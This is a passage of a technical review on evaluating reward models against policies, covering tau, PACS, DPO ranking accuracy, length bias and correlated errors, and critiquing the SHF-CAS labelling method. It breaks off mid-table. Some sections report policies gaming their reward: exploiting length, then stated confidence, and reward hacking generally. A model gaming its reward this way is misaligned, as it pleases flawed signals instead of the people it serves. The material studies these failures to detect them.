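Suppose one prompt has three short answers with rewards of 4, 5 and 6 and log-probabilities of −10, −12 and −14. Another has three long answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and log-probabilities of −100, −110 and −120. Within each prompt, the reward ranking is the reverse of the log-probability ranking, so the average τ is −1. But if we combine all six answers into one list, the nine pairs that mix the two prompts are all concordant, and τ is (9 − 6)/15 = +0.2. Subtracting 10 from every reward for the first prompt doesn't change any predicted preference between answers to the same prompt, but it lowers the combined τ to −1.

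The problem gets worse as the number of prompts grows. With eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a combined list contains about 32 million pairs, and only 28,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, are pairs of responses to the same prompt. The combined τ would depend almost entirely on differences between prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by computing τ-b for each prompt and averaging the results.

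### Ranking accuracy after preference training

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) also used rankings to study what preference training does to a language model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, they measured what they call ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the response people preferred at least as high a probability as the one they rejected. For a dataset with two responses per prompt and no ties, the average τ is twice the ranking accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to an average τ of 0.2.

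Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four well-known 7-billion-parameter models scored only 40% to 42% with summed log-probabilities, which is worse than guessing, and 53% or 54% with per-token log-probabilities. Length probably explains much of the difference, since people tend to prefer longer responses.

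Chen and colleagues then calculated how accurate the models could have been if training had reached its optimum. If a share α of raters prefers response y_w to response y_l, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the solution of the penalised objective again, with the raters' votes in place of the rewards. For example, the base model gives response A a summed log-probability 24 higher than response B's. With β = 0.1, a 90% majority for B raises B's log-probability relative to A's by only 10 × log 9 ≈ 22, so A would remain more probable even after perfect training. To overtake A, B would need about 92% of the votes.

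Even so, the calculated accuracies were far above the measured ones. With summed log-probabilities, each of the four models had a median calculated accuracy between 93% and 99% over a range of β values. Where all raters agreed, Chen and colleagues had to replace α = 1 with a slightly lower number to keep the ratio finite. The calculated accuracy depends partly on that number, but this can hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points.

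They used DPO to train three models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue. The training loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, the policy had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the base model ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

The DPO loss explains why. Let c be the amount by which the base model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on the pair is at most

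$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

At the start of training, the loss is log 2 = 0.69 for every pair. If people prefer B to A in the example above, then c = 24, and with β = 0.1 the loss has to fall to 0.087 before the order changes. When the policy has closed half of the gap, the loss has fallen by 62%, to 0.26, but A is still more probable than B. Summed log-probabilities of long responses often differ by much more than 24, and Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer.

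*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) traces the same problem to the size of the updates. DPO scales each update by a factor that depends on the implicit margin, not on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. In the example, the factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.23 once half of the gap is closed, so training slows while the order is still wrong. A pair that the base model ranked correctly by the same distance also starts at 0.5, although its order needs no correction. SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, also keeps updating on pairs that are already in the right order.

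Their remedy gives each pair its own target margin, which is zero for a correctly ranked pair and larger for a wrongly ranked one. They report higher ranking accuracy and better benchmark results. The method assumes that the labels are right. Pushing hardest on wrongly ranked pairs could be risky with noisy data, since *Less is More* found that training on the pairs a model most strongly contradicts could do serious damage.

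These findings are another reason to check a trained policy using its implicit rewards. The policy's ranking by probability mostly reflects the base model's, so training may have had an effect even if τ between the policy and the reward model is low.

Higher ranking accuracy is not always an improvement, either. Chen and colleagues tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO training and had GPT-4 compare its responses with a baseline's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suggest that widening the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired before preference training. They ran their training experiments on only one dataset, and they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

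### Agreement between generation and judgment

A language model can also disagree with itself. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely a model is to generate an answer with how strongly it endorses the same answer when asked a yes-or-no question. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was a relatively unlikely completion of "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, "fruit" was its most likely completion for olives, but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

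In this study, the generation score is the log-odds of the answer's first token, and the judgment score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Rodriguez and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between the two scores over all questions and answers together, because they want a model's confidence to be consistent across questions. They recognise that this can overstate the agreement, because the overall correlation will be high if both scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, even if they agree on little else. On a task about category membership, with statements such as "a bee is an insect", the correlation for Gemma was 0.76 overall, but only 0.55 among the correct answers and 0.45 among the incorrect ones.

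To improve the agreement, they trained the model on pairs of answers with clearly different generation scores, so that it would be more likely to say "yes" to the higher-scoring answer. The overall correlation rose by an average of 0.32 across models and tasks. For Gemma on the category task, it reached 0.94, and it was almost as high within each group of answers.

Results on a second task, choosing a word that can replace another in a sentence, show the risk of treating agreement as a goal in itself. Training raised Gemma's correlation from 0.58 to 0.77 and left its yes-or-no judgments about as accurate as before, but the model became much worse at generating correct answers. A simple rule that accepted any answer among the model's 100 most probable tokens classified 77.7% of the answers correctly before training and 51.1% afterwards. The average reciprocal rank of the correct answers fell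 from 0.179 to 0.0002, so they were typically thousands of places down the list.

The experiment did not involve a reward model. But a developer who trained a policy and a reward model to agree could face the same problem, and would also lose their disagreement as a warning sign.

### Predicting the result of training on a reward model

A ranking measure would be most useful if it could predict, before any training, how well a policy will turn out. Wen and colleagues tested whether the agreement between two reward models can do this. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels reversed, and then optimised a policy against each one. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

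For each combination, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. If the first gain is 0.6 and the second is 1, the ratio is 0.6, and the developer has lost 40% of the possible improvement by using the proxy. This loss is called policy regret. The policies came from best-of-n sampling, which picks the response with the highest reward from many candidates, and from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here without a KL penalty.

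The table gives the Spearman correlation between several measures of agreement and the results of optimisation. A higher figure means a better prediction.

| Measure | Responses per prompt | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 2 | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 5 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 5 | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's correlation | 5 | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Reciprocal rank | 5 | 0.650 | 0.675 |
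| NDCG | 5 | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 5 | 0.677 | 0.688 |

All the measures based on five responses predicted the results slightly better than accuracy on a single pair, and their predictions were more stable. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test with new samples of responses, the best-of-n figure varied by about 0.04 for two responses and by less than half that for τ-b with five.

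The differences among the five-response measures are too small to choose between them. Wen and colleagues describe ties as rare, and without ties, average accuracy and average τ-b carry the same information and should predict equally well. The table's figures for these two measures still differ by 0.009 and 0.015, so gaps of this size probably come from random variation.

Chatterjee's ξ has the highest figures, but it would be a poor choice for finding conflicts. It sorts the responses by one score and measures how much the ranks by the other score jump between neighbours:

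$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_i |R_{i+1}-R_i|}{N^2-1}.$$

With eight responses, ξ is 0.67 both when the rankings are identical and when one is the reverse of the other, because neighbouring ranks differ by one either way. This did little harm in the experiment, where the reward models all learned from versions of the same data, but a policy and a reward model may well rank responses in opposite orders.

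More responses also require more labelling. When Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. When they instead fixed the number of comparisons made by simulated, error-prone labellers, extra responses per prompt still helped with best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded, and made no significant difference with PPO. Computing τ between a policy and a reward model requires no labels, so this limit does not apply.

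Which part of the ranking mattered most depended on the optimisation method. For PPO, the most informative pairs had a preferred response from near the top of the gold ranking and a rejected one from the middle. For best-of-n, the preferred response came from the middle and the rejected one from lower down. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so agreement about the best responses matters more. This is an argument for measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking, though in the table reciprocal rank and NDCG did not predict PPO results better than τ-b.

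LMArena, which runs the Chatbot Arena website, found a less encouraging result in an experiment described in both *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* and *preference proxy evaluations*. Nine reward models each chose the best and worst answers to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each model's choices to train a version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. They then collected 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models. The reward models' accuracy was the best predictor of the votes, while Kendall's and Spearman's correlations had almost no predictive value. With only nine reward models, however, the experiment could easily miss a moderate relationship, because a Spearman correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.35. The result may also depend on what the correlations ranked, since ranking whole models differs from ranking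 responses to one prompt.

Rank measures can also check reward functions outside language modelling. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses τ-b to compare a person's ranking of possible behaviours, such as those of a self-driving car, with the ranking that a reward function implies. The person does not have to rank every pair. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) generates the ranking automatically. It builds a series of policies, each better than the one before, and its Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) measures how well a reward model's preferences match that order. The method requires neither the true reward nor reinforcement learning on the reward model. In tests on simple grid worlds and simulated control tasks, PPAC evaluated reward models better than existing measures.

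PPAC compares the reward model's ranking with an order that is correct by construction, so a low score is evidence of errors in the reward model's ranking. A low τ between a base model and a reward model is harder to interpret, because the base model's ranking isn't guaranteed to be correct. Wang and colleagues did not test PPAC on a language model, which would require a series of policies whose order of quality is already known.

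## What high and low scores can mean

A high PACS or a low τ can have causes other than a faulty reward. Both measures are based on the assumption that the more probable of two responses normally has the higher reward. But the most probable text is rarely the best, so even a flawless reward model will sometimes disagree with the policy.

### Very probable text

*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how a text's probability relates to its quality as judged by human readers. Several studies found that quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls. One of them, by Meister and colleagues (2022), places the turning point near the entropy of human-written text, which is the average negative log-probability of what people write. For example, a reply that repeats one stock phrase can be much more probable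 than anything a person would write.

Suppose five responses of equal length have per-token log-probabilities of −3.0, −2.5, −2.0, −1.5 and −1.0, and a flawless reward model gives them 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Four pairs are concordant, four are discordant and two are tied, so τ is 0, the value expected if the two models' scores were unrelated. The PACS scores are 0.35, 0.97, 1.60, 0.44 and 2.48. The highest belongs to the most probable response, which correctly receives a low reward, and the second highest belongs to the best response. A plot of reward against log-probability for a few hundred responses would show reward rising and then falling, a pattern that a single correlation can't show.

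### Averages that reverse the relationship

Tan and colleagues mainly study what happens after training. They start from the optimum of the penalised objective, which in logarithms is

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

If we draw N responses from π*, the average of log π*(y) approaches a fixed number, the negative of the policy's entropy, as N grows. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average differs from that number by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log π*(y). Since log Z is also fixed, the average base log-probability plus the average of r/β must be nearly constant in a large sample. Tan and colleagues conclude that when one of these averages is higher, the other is lower. With β = 0.1, a sample whose average base log-probability is 20 lower should have an average reward 2 points higher.

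Tan and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that had gone through RLHF for helpfulness. The model answered 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across individual responses, base log-probability and reward had a rank correlation of 0.38. The researchers then built corpora of 200,000 responses, each drawn with replacement from the output of one sampling setting. Across corpora, average log-probability and average reward had a Pearson correlation of −0.93. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between individual cases reverses when one compares groups.

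The proof explains less of the reversal than it seems to. Averages of independent draws have the same correlation as the draws themselves. If more probable responses tend to get higher rewards within one sampling setting, corpora from that setting will therefore also show a positive correlation, which is consistent with the theorem. Suppose log π_base and r/β are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 20. For corpora of 10,000 responses, the average of each has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the sum of the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.28. The sum is nearly constant, as the theorem requires, even though neither average predicts the other.

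An average over 200,000 draws hardly varies within one setting, so the 50,000 corpora amount to about 25 distinct points. The −0.93 must therefore come mainly from differences between the 25 settings. Higher temperatures gave a lower average log-probability and a higher average reward.

A developer who compares average reward with average log-probability across temperatures, training checkpoints or models may therefore see a strong conflict even when the two models agree about most individual responses. It is safer to compute the correlation separately for each prompt and sampling setting, then average the results. The correlation of 0.38 still pools 1,000 prompts, and some of it may come from easy prompts whose answers are both probable and highly rewarded.

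### Length

Summed log-probabilities tend to be lower for longer answers. A reward model that favours long answers will therefore appear to disagree with the policy, and one that favours short answers will appear to agree with it, which can hide a real conflict.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length bias in both directions among five reward models. They used maths problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words on average). An unbiased model would prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often, but none of the five did. An older model, built on DeBERTa, favoured the wordy versions, although it did no better than chance on answers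 of ordinary length. Several newer models penalised wordiness so heavily that they could prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

It therefore makes sense to measure the length bias of the reward model in use. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does this by fitting the log-odds that a model picks one of two candidates to a + b × (difference in tokens), where a is the preference at equal length and b is the effect of each extra token. On a task that compares two short scenarios, b was between 0.07 and 0.14 for every model. At 0.14, ten extra tokens would turn an even choice into an 80% preference for the longer candidate. The paired scenarios had nearly the same length, though, so correcting for length changed accuracy by no more than 0.03.

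A similar correction works for PACS. A developer can fit one straight line to reward against length and another to summed log-probability against length, then compute PACS from the differences between the actual scores and the lines. In the six-response example, the correction raises PACS for F, the overrated text, from 1.79 to 4.04, now the highest score, and lowers it for A, the short ordinary answer, from 3.20 to 2.30. Six points are too few to estimate a slope reliably, so a developer should fit the lines to the responses for all prompts, after subtracting each prompt's own averages. The correction will also remove any reward that longer answers earned by being more complete.

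Changing the reward used in training is riskier. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a fixed amount of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the length penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

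Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy had moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. This fits a result from Fein and colleagues, who tested five reward models, including the one in this experiment. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it came with an expression of doubt.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a successful correction and a harmful substitution can produce identical scores on a fixed evaluation set, even when the evaluator knows the true rewards. A fall in PACS after a length correction is therefore weak evidence that the reward has improved. The researchers recommend sampling from policies optimised on the corrected reward and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in those samples.

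### Ranking errors that do little harm

Some errors in the reward are real but hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of their analysis there is no KL penalty, and each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. The logit of response y then changes at the rate

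$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. A wrong reward that is still below the average does not promote a response, so it is usually harmless unless the response was the best one available. A wrong reward for very improbable responses also has little effect, because their low probability multiplies it.

An error in the reward model can even speed up training. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1% and a true reward of 1, a mediocre response has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.8, and the remaining responses share the other 69% and have a reward of −1 each. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, while the best response's logit rises at only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy will first concentrate on the mediocre response, and Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting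 delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is improbable enough at the start. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best response's logit rises. PACS might flag this error even though it helps training, because the mediocre response is probable and now has a low reward.

They saw a similar effect when training a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. If one constraint was much easier at first, rewarding each separately could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both.

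High rewards on improbable text may still be a concern despite the result about improbable responses, because that result depends on the combined probability of all responses with wrong rewards. A single 300-token response may have a negligible probability even when responses with the same fault make up 1% of what the policy writes. The guarantee also weakens exponentially as training continues, so longer training requires a smaller starting probability for it to hold.

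Shang and colleagues used the theory to define a "harm-aware" accuracy for reward models. Unlike ordinary ranking accuracy, it ignores a misranked pair if the worse response's reward is below the policy's average reward for that prompt. For instance, if the average is 1.5, it ignores a pair in which the worse response gets 0.8 and the better one gets 0.5.

To test the measure, four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters were each trained against 13 reward models, with another reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to pairs of probable responses did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should. Wen and colleagues had found correlations above 0.6, but their ten reward models differed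 only in the share of reversed labels, a much simpler kind of variation.

The average reward is easy to compute, so a developer can use it to sort conflicts. Training is unlikely to promote a response with a below-average reward, even if its PACS is high. Such a response deserves attention mainly when it may be the best answer to the prompt, like the harmless answer that received −3.69 in the safety exercise.

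### When accuracy does not carry over to the policy

Work on personalised alignment, which adapts a model to individual users' tastes, gives another reason not to treat a score as a forecast. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system adds a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each candidate token and picks the token with the highest total, without further training of the policy. Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy as how often this combined score ranks a user's preferred response above the rejected one.

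The reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted policy accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, Kendall's τ between the two across methods was 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09 for three policy sizes. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from a varied group of people, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

These values rest on very few methods, with only eight having both figures in the Reddit comparison. For eight unrelated pairs of values, τ has a standard deviation of 0.29, so eight methods are too few to distinguish a moderate relationship from none. Rezk and colleagues' printed averages for the eight methods give τ values of 0.21, −0.14 and −0.14, so they probably computed the published values from individual runs.

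Their new benchmark, Pref-LaMP, provides stronger evidence because it compares the generated text with something the user wrote. The model writes a title for a researcher's abstract, which is then compared with the researcher's own title. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, a general reward model was 85.0% accurate and a personalised one called LoRE was 65.6% accurate, but titles generated with their guidance had the same average word overlap with the real ones, 45.14 out of 100. Unguided titles scored 44.86. Across methods, neither reward accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted the overlap, and all the τ values were slightly negative.

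The identical scores suggest that the policy's own probabilities decided most of the words and the reward changed very little. In that case, even a serious conflict between the two would have had no visible effect. The weight on the reward matters here, just as β does in training.

The test data may also be part of the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on its own benchmark correlates much better with the quality of the resulting policies than accuracy on other benchmarks does, for both best-of-n sampling and PPO.

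### When both models are wrong

Agreement can be misleading too, because both models can misrank the same pair. Suppose a policy and a reward model each misrank 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of pairs and exactly one is wrong on 32%, so the models disagree on 16 of every 20 pairs that the reward model misranks. If both are instead wrong on 12% of pairs, with the same individual error rates, they disagree on only 8 of those 20. Agreement rises from 68% to 84%, so the two models look better even though the metric misses more errors.

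A language model and a reward model can share errors because they were built on the same pretrained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that a reward model keeps some of the preferences of the language model it was built on. They had ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma, score a standard list of value-related words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

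The same difference appeared in the log-probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. This matters for PACS and τ because both scores they compare contain the inherited preference. If a policy and a reward model both come from Gemma, they may agree that "love" is a better answer than "freedom" partly because of their shared origin.

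To see whether preference data removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 preference pairs seemed necessary to remove most of it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two families after that many pairs. Two published reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve the base models' ability to generate text and may have preserved the base models' preferences as well.

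These experiments use one-word answers to questions with no correct answer, so they show shared preferences, not shared mistakes. They also suggest that a Gemma policy and a Llama reward model may rank the same two words in opposite orders because they come from different model families, without either being wrong. One way to check whether this explains a conflict is to train a second reward model on the same preference data, starting from the policy's own base model. If the conflict disappears, the difference between the families probably caused it.

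Fein and colleagues cite a related finding that reward models rank text from language models in their own family slightly higher. When all the responses to a prompt come from one policy, this bonus should raise their rewards by similar amounts and largely cancel out in both metrics. But it can distort the ranking when the responses come from several models.

Models without a common ancestor also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Part of the excess occurs because some wrong options are more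 tempting than others, but a comparison between two models will still miss the errors they share.

On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those two factors. Replacing a weak reward model with a strong one may therefore remove errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect through disagreement.

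*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. But each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and sharing the same outcomes is enough to make the models' errors correlate. If two models' forecasts were unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half of the events occurred, their errors would correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. So the study is weaker evidence of shared faults than the multiple-choice results.

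Adjusting PACS or τ cannot reveal an error that both models make, so finding one requires another source of information. A second reward model is the cheaper source, and it should have a different base model, developer and set of preference data. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it will catch some shared errors and repeat others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why combining several reward models reduces reward hacking, but averaging cannot remove the errors they share. If the errors of k models have equal variance and correlation c, the variance of their average is c + (1 − c)/k times that of one model. With c = 0.6, four models reduce the variance by only 30%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 40%.

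Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and they advise calibrating such judgments against correct answers. For a disagreement metric, people can do this by checking a random sample of the cases on which the two models agree. If 5% of those cases are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

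### Checks for common patterns

| Score pattern | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, low log-probability | Overrated text, a good answer in unusual wording, or length | Remove the effect of length, score a paraphrase, then have a person read the response |
| Low reward, high log-probability | A bad answer that the policy favours, bland or repetitive text, or a good answer that the reward model underrates | Plot reward against log-probability, and have a person compare the response with the highest-scoring ones |
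| High PACS, reward below the prompt's average | An error with little effect on training, or suppression of the best answer | Have a person judge whether any other response to the prompt is better |
| Averages conflict but single responses agree | A mixture of temperatures, checkpoints or models | Correlate within one prompt and one sampling setting, then average |
| Low τ between models from different families | Inherited tastes, or an error in either model | Train a reward model on the same data from the policy's base model |
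| High τ and low PACS | Two correct rankings, or an error that both models share | Score the responses with an unrelated reward model, and have people read a random sample |

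## Sending conflicts to human labellers

Liu and colleagues use an algorithm called Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS) to decide which responses people should check. It collects new labels for the prompts with the strongest conflicts, corrects the reward model with those labels, and trains the policy on the corrected reward.

### How the algorithm works

The developer chooses the number of responses per prompt (N), a cut-off for τ, a cut-off for average PACS (written δ), a labelling budget and a maximum number of rounds. Each round has six steps:

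1. Sample N responses to every training prompt from the base model, and compute τ for each prompt.
2. If τ is below its cut-off, compute PACS for each response. If the average is above δ, add the prompt and all N responses to the conflict set.
3. If the conflict set exceeds the budget, keep the responses whose prompts have the highest average PACS.
4. Ask people for feedback on the conflict set, and subtract its size from the budget.
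5. Fine-tune the reward model on the new feedback.
6. Train the policy with the new reward model on the whole training set, including the prompts without conflicts.

The new policy and reward model then replace the old ones. The loop ends when no prompt qualifies, when the budget runs out or after the last round. A policy that has just learned from a reward model tends to agree with it, even where both are wrong, so running out of conflicts is not strong evidence of success.

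Because step 2 averages PACS over the prompt, it can miss a single extreme response. If one of eight responses has the highest possible PACS, 5.29, the other seven have 0.76 each, so the average is only 1.32. The lowest δ in the safety experiment below is 1.4, so SHF-CAS would skip this prompt. To catch such responses, a developer could remove near-duplicates, select prompts by their highest PACS, and send labellers the flagged response with one or two ordinary ones for comparison. Labellers would then also read only two or three responses per prompt instead of eight.

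The two cut-offs overlap a lot, because a prompt can pass δ = 1.6 only if the linear correlation between its rewards and log-probabilities is −0.28 or lower, and most such prompts will also have a negative τ. The number of prompts that pass depends heavily on δ. If rewards and log-probabilities were unrelated, roughly 15% of prompts with eight responses would have an average above 1.4, but only about 2% would have an average above 1.6.

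### The experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness. The safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with 73,900 training examples and 8,200 test examples. Each example has a prompt, two responses, a label for the safer response and tags from a list of 19 categories of harm. For the policy, they fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models, on seven of the categories. For the reward model, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on eight categories. The two sets had one category in common, so five of the 19 were in neither set.

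The helpfulness experiment used the helpful part of Anthropic's dialogue data, which has 161,000 training comparisons. The policy trained on 30% of the data and the reward model on another 30%, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

Both experiments used eight responses per prompt. If each training example counts as one prompt, the safety data requires generating about 590,000 responses before any labelling starts. The main results come from a single round with an unlimited budget, so they do not show how well the method works when labels are scarce.

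Liu and colleagues used models in place of human labellers because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. The labels came from a stronger reward model with 7 billion parameters in one version and from GPT-4o in the other. The stronger reward model for safety had been trained on the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so it had seen every category. Using models leaves open how well the method works with people, who may find the conflicting cases hard to judge.

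There were three alternatives to SHF-CAS:

- Plain PPO trains the policy on the original reward model, without new labels.
- RSO, a rejection-sampling method, samples responses and filters them by the original reward.
- Random selection uses randomly chosen prompts and responses, equal in number to those that SHF-CAS selects.

A gold reward model scored the final policies. On safety, where lower is better, plain PPO scored 3.92 and RSO scored 2.84. On helpfulness, where higher is better, plain PPO scored −2.32 and RSO scored −1.02. The table gives the scores for the other two methods.

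| Task and cut-off | Random, model labels | SHF-CAS, model labels | Random, GPT-4o labels | SHF-CAS, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, δ = 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Safety, δ = 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Safety, δ = 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness, δ = 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, δ = 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Helpfulness, δ = 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

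SHF-CAS did better than random selection in all twelve comparisons. It also did better on safety with GPT-4o's labels than with the reward model's. This is reassuring because the model that supplied the labels in the first version also seems to have graded the final policies, which would favour any method that used its labels.

However, the table has no entry for the base model before PPO, so it does not show whether training on the original reward made the policy less safe or improved its safety too little. It also gives one number per setting, with no measure of how much results vary between runs.

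### How much of the gain comes from targeting

Plain PPO uses no new labels, so comparing it with SHF-CAS mixes two effects. The difference between PPO and random selection shows the benefit of the extra labels, and the difference between random selection and SHF-CAS shows the benefit of choosing them by conflict.

On safety with δ = 1.6 and model labels, the score improves by 6.82. Random selection accounts for 4.56 of this and targeting for the other 2.26, or about a third. On helpfulness with δ = 1.5, the score improves by 5.68, of which targeting accounts for 2.33, or 41%. Across all settings, targeting accounts for 25% to 33% of the improvement on safety and 36% to 45% on helpfulness. Targeting therefore seems useful, but more than half of the improvement would have come from labelling random responses.

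Liu and colleagues also conclude that a higher δ consistently improves the policy even though it selects fewer responses, which they take as evidence that the most severe conflicts are the most valuable to label. The table only partly supports this. Nearly all of the improvement in safety comes between δ = 1.5 and δ = 1.6, and the helpfulness scores fall slightly between 1.0 and 1.2 before rising at 1.5.

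Random selection also improves as δ rises. With model labels, raising δ from 1.4 to 1.6 improves the safety score by 4.49 for SHF-CAS and 2.91 for random selection. For random selection, δ should affect only the number of responses, so fewer labels apparently led to a much safer policy. Raising δ from 1.0 to 1.5 improves the helpfulness score by 1.03 for SHF-CAS and 0.81 for random selection. Most of the improvement with δ therefore can't come from finding more severe conflicts.

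One possible reason is that the training runs differed in length. Liu and colleagues describe the random variant as PPO on the randomly sampled set. If this is literally true, the random variant used a smaller set, which would mean less training and so less over-optimisation of a faulty reward. If SHF-CAS trained on the whole dataset, as step 6 requires, the two methods would differ in more than their choice of labels. Large variation between runs is another possible reason. A fairer test would fix the number of labels and training steps, and repeat every run with several random seeds.

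### The published PACS and τ values

Liu and colleagues also report average PACS and τ for each trained policy, this time measured against the gold reward. These figures are hard to reconcile with the two metrics' definitions.

If the scores are jointly normal, an average PACS implies a correlation ρ, which gives τ through the standard formula τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. Real scores will depart from normality, and averaging over prompts adds some error, so the implied values in the table are only a rough guide. All rows for random selection and SHF-CAS use model labels.

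| Task and method | Published PACS | τ implied by PACS | Published τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, PPO | 1.11 | 0.02 | 0.042 |
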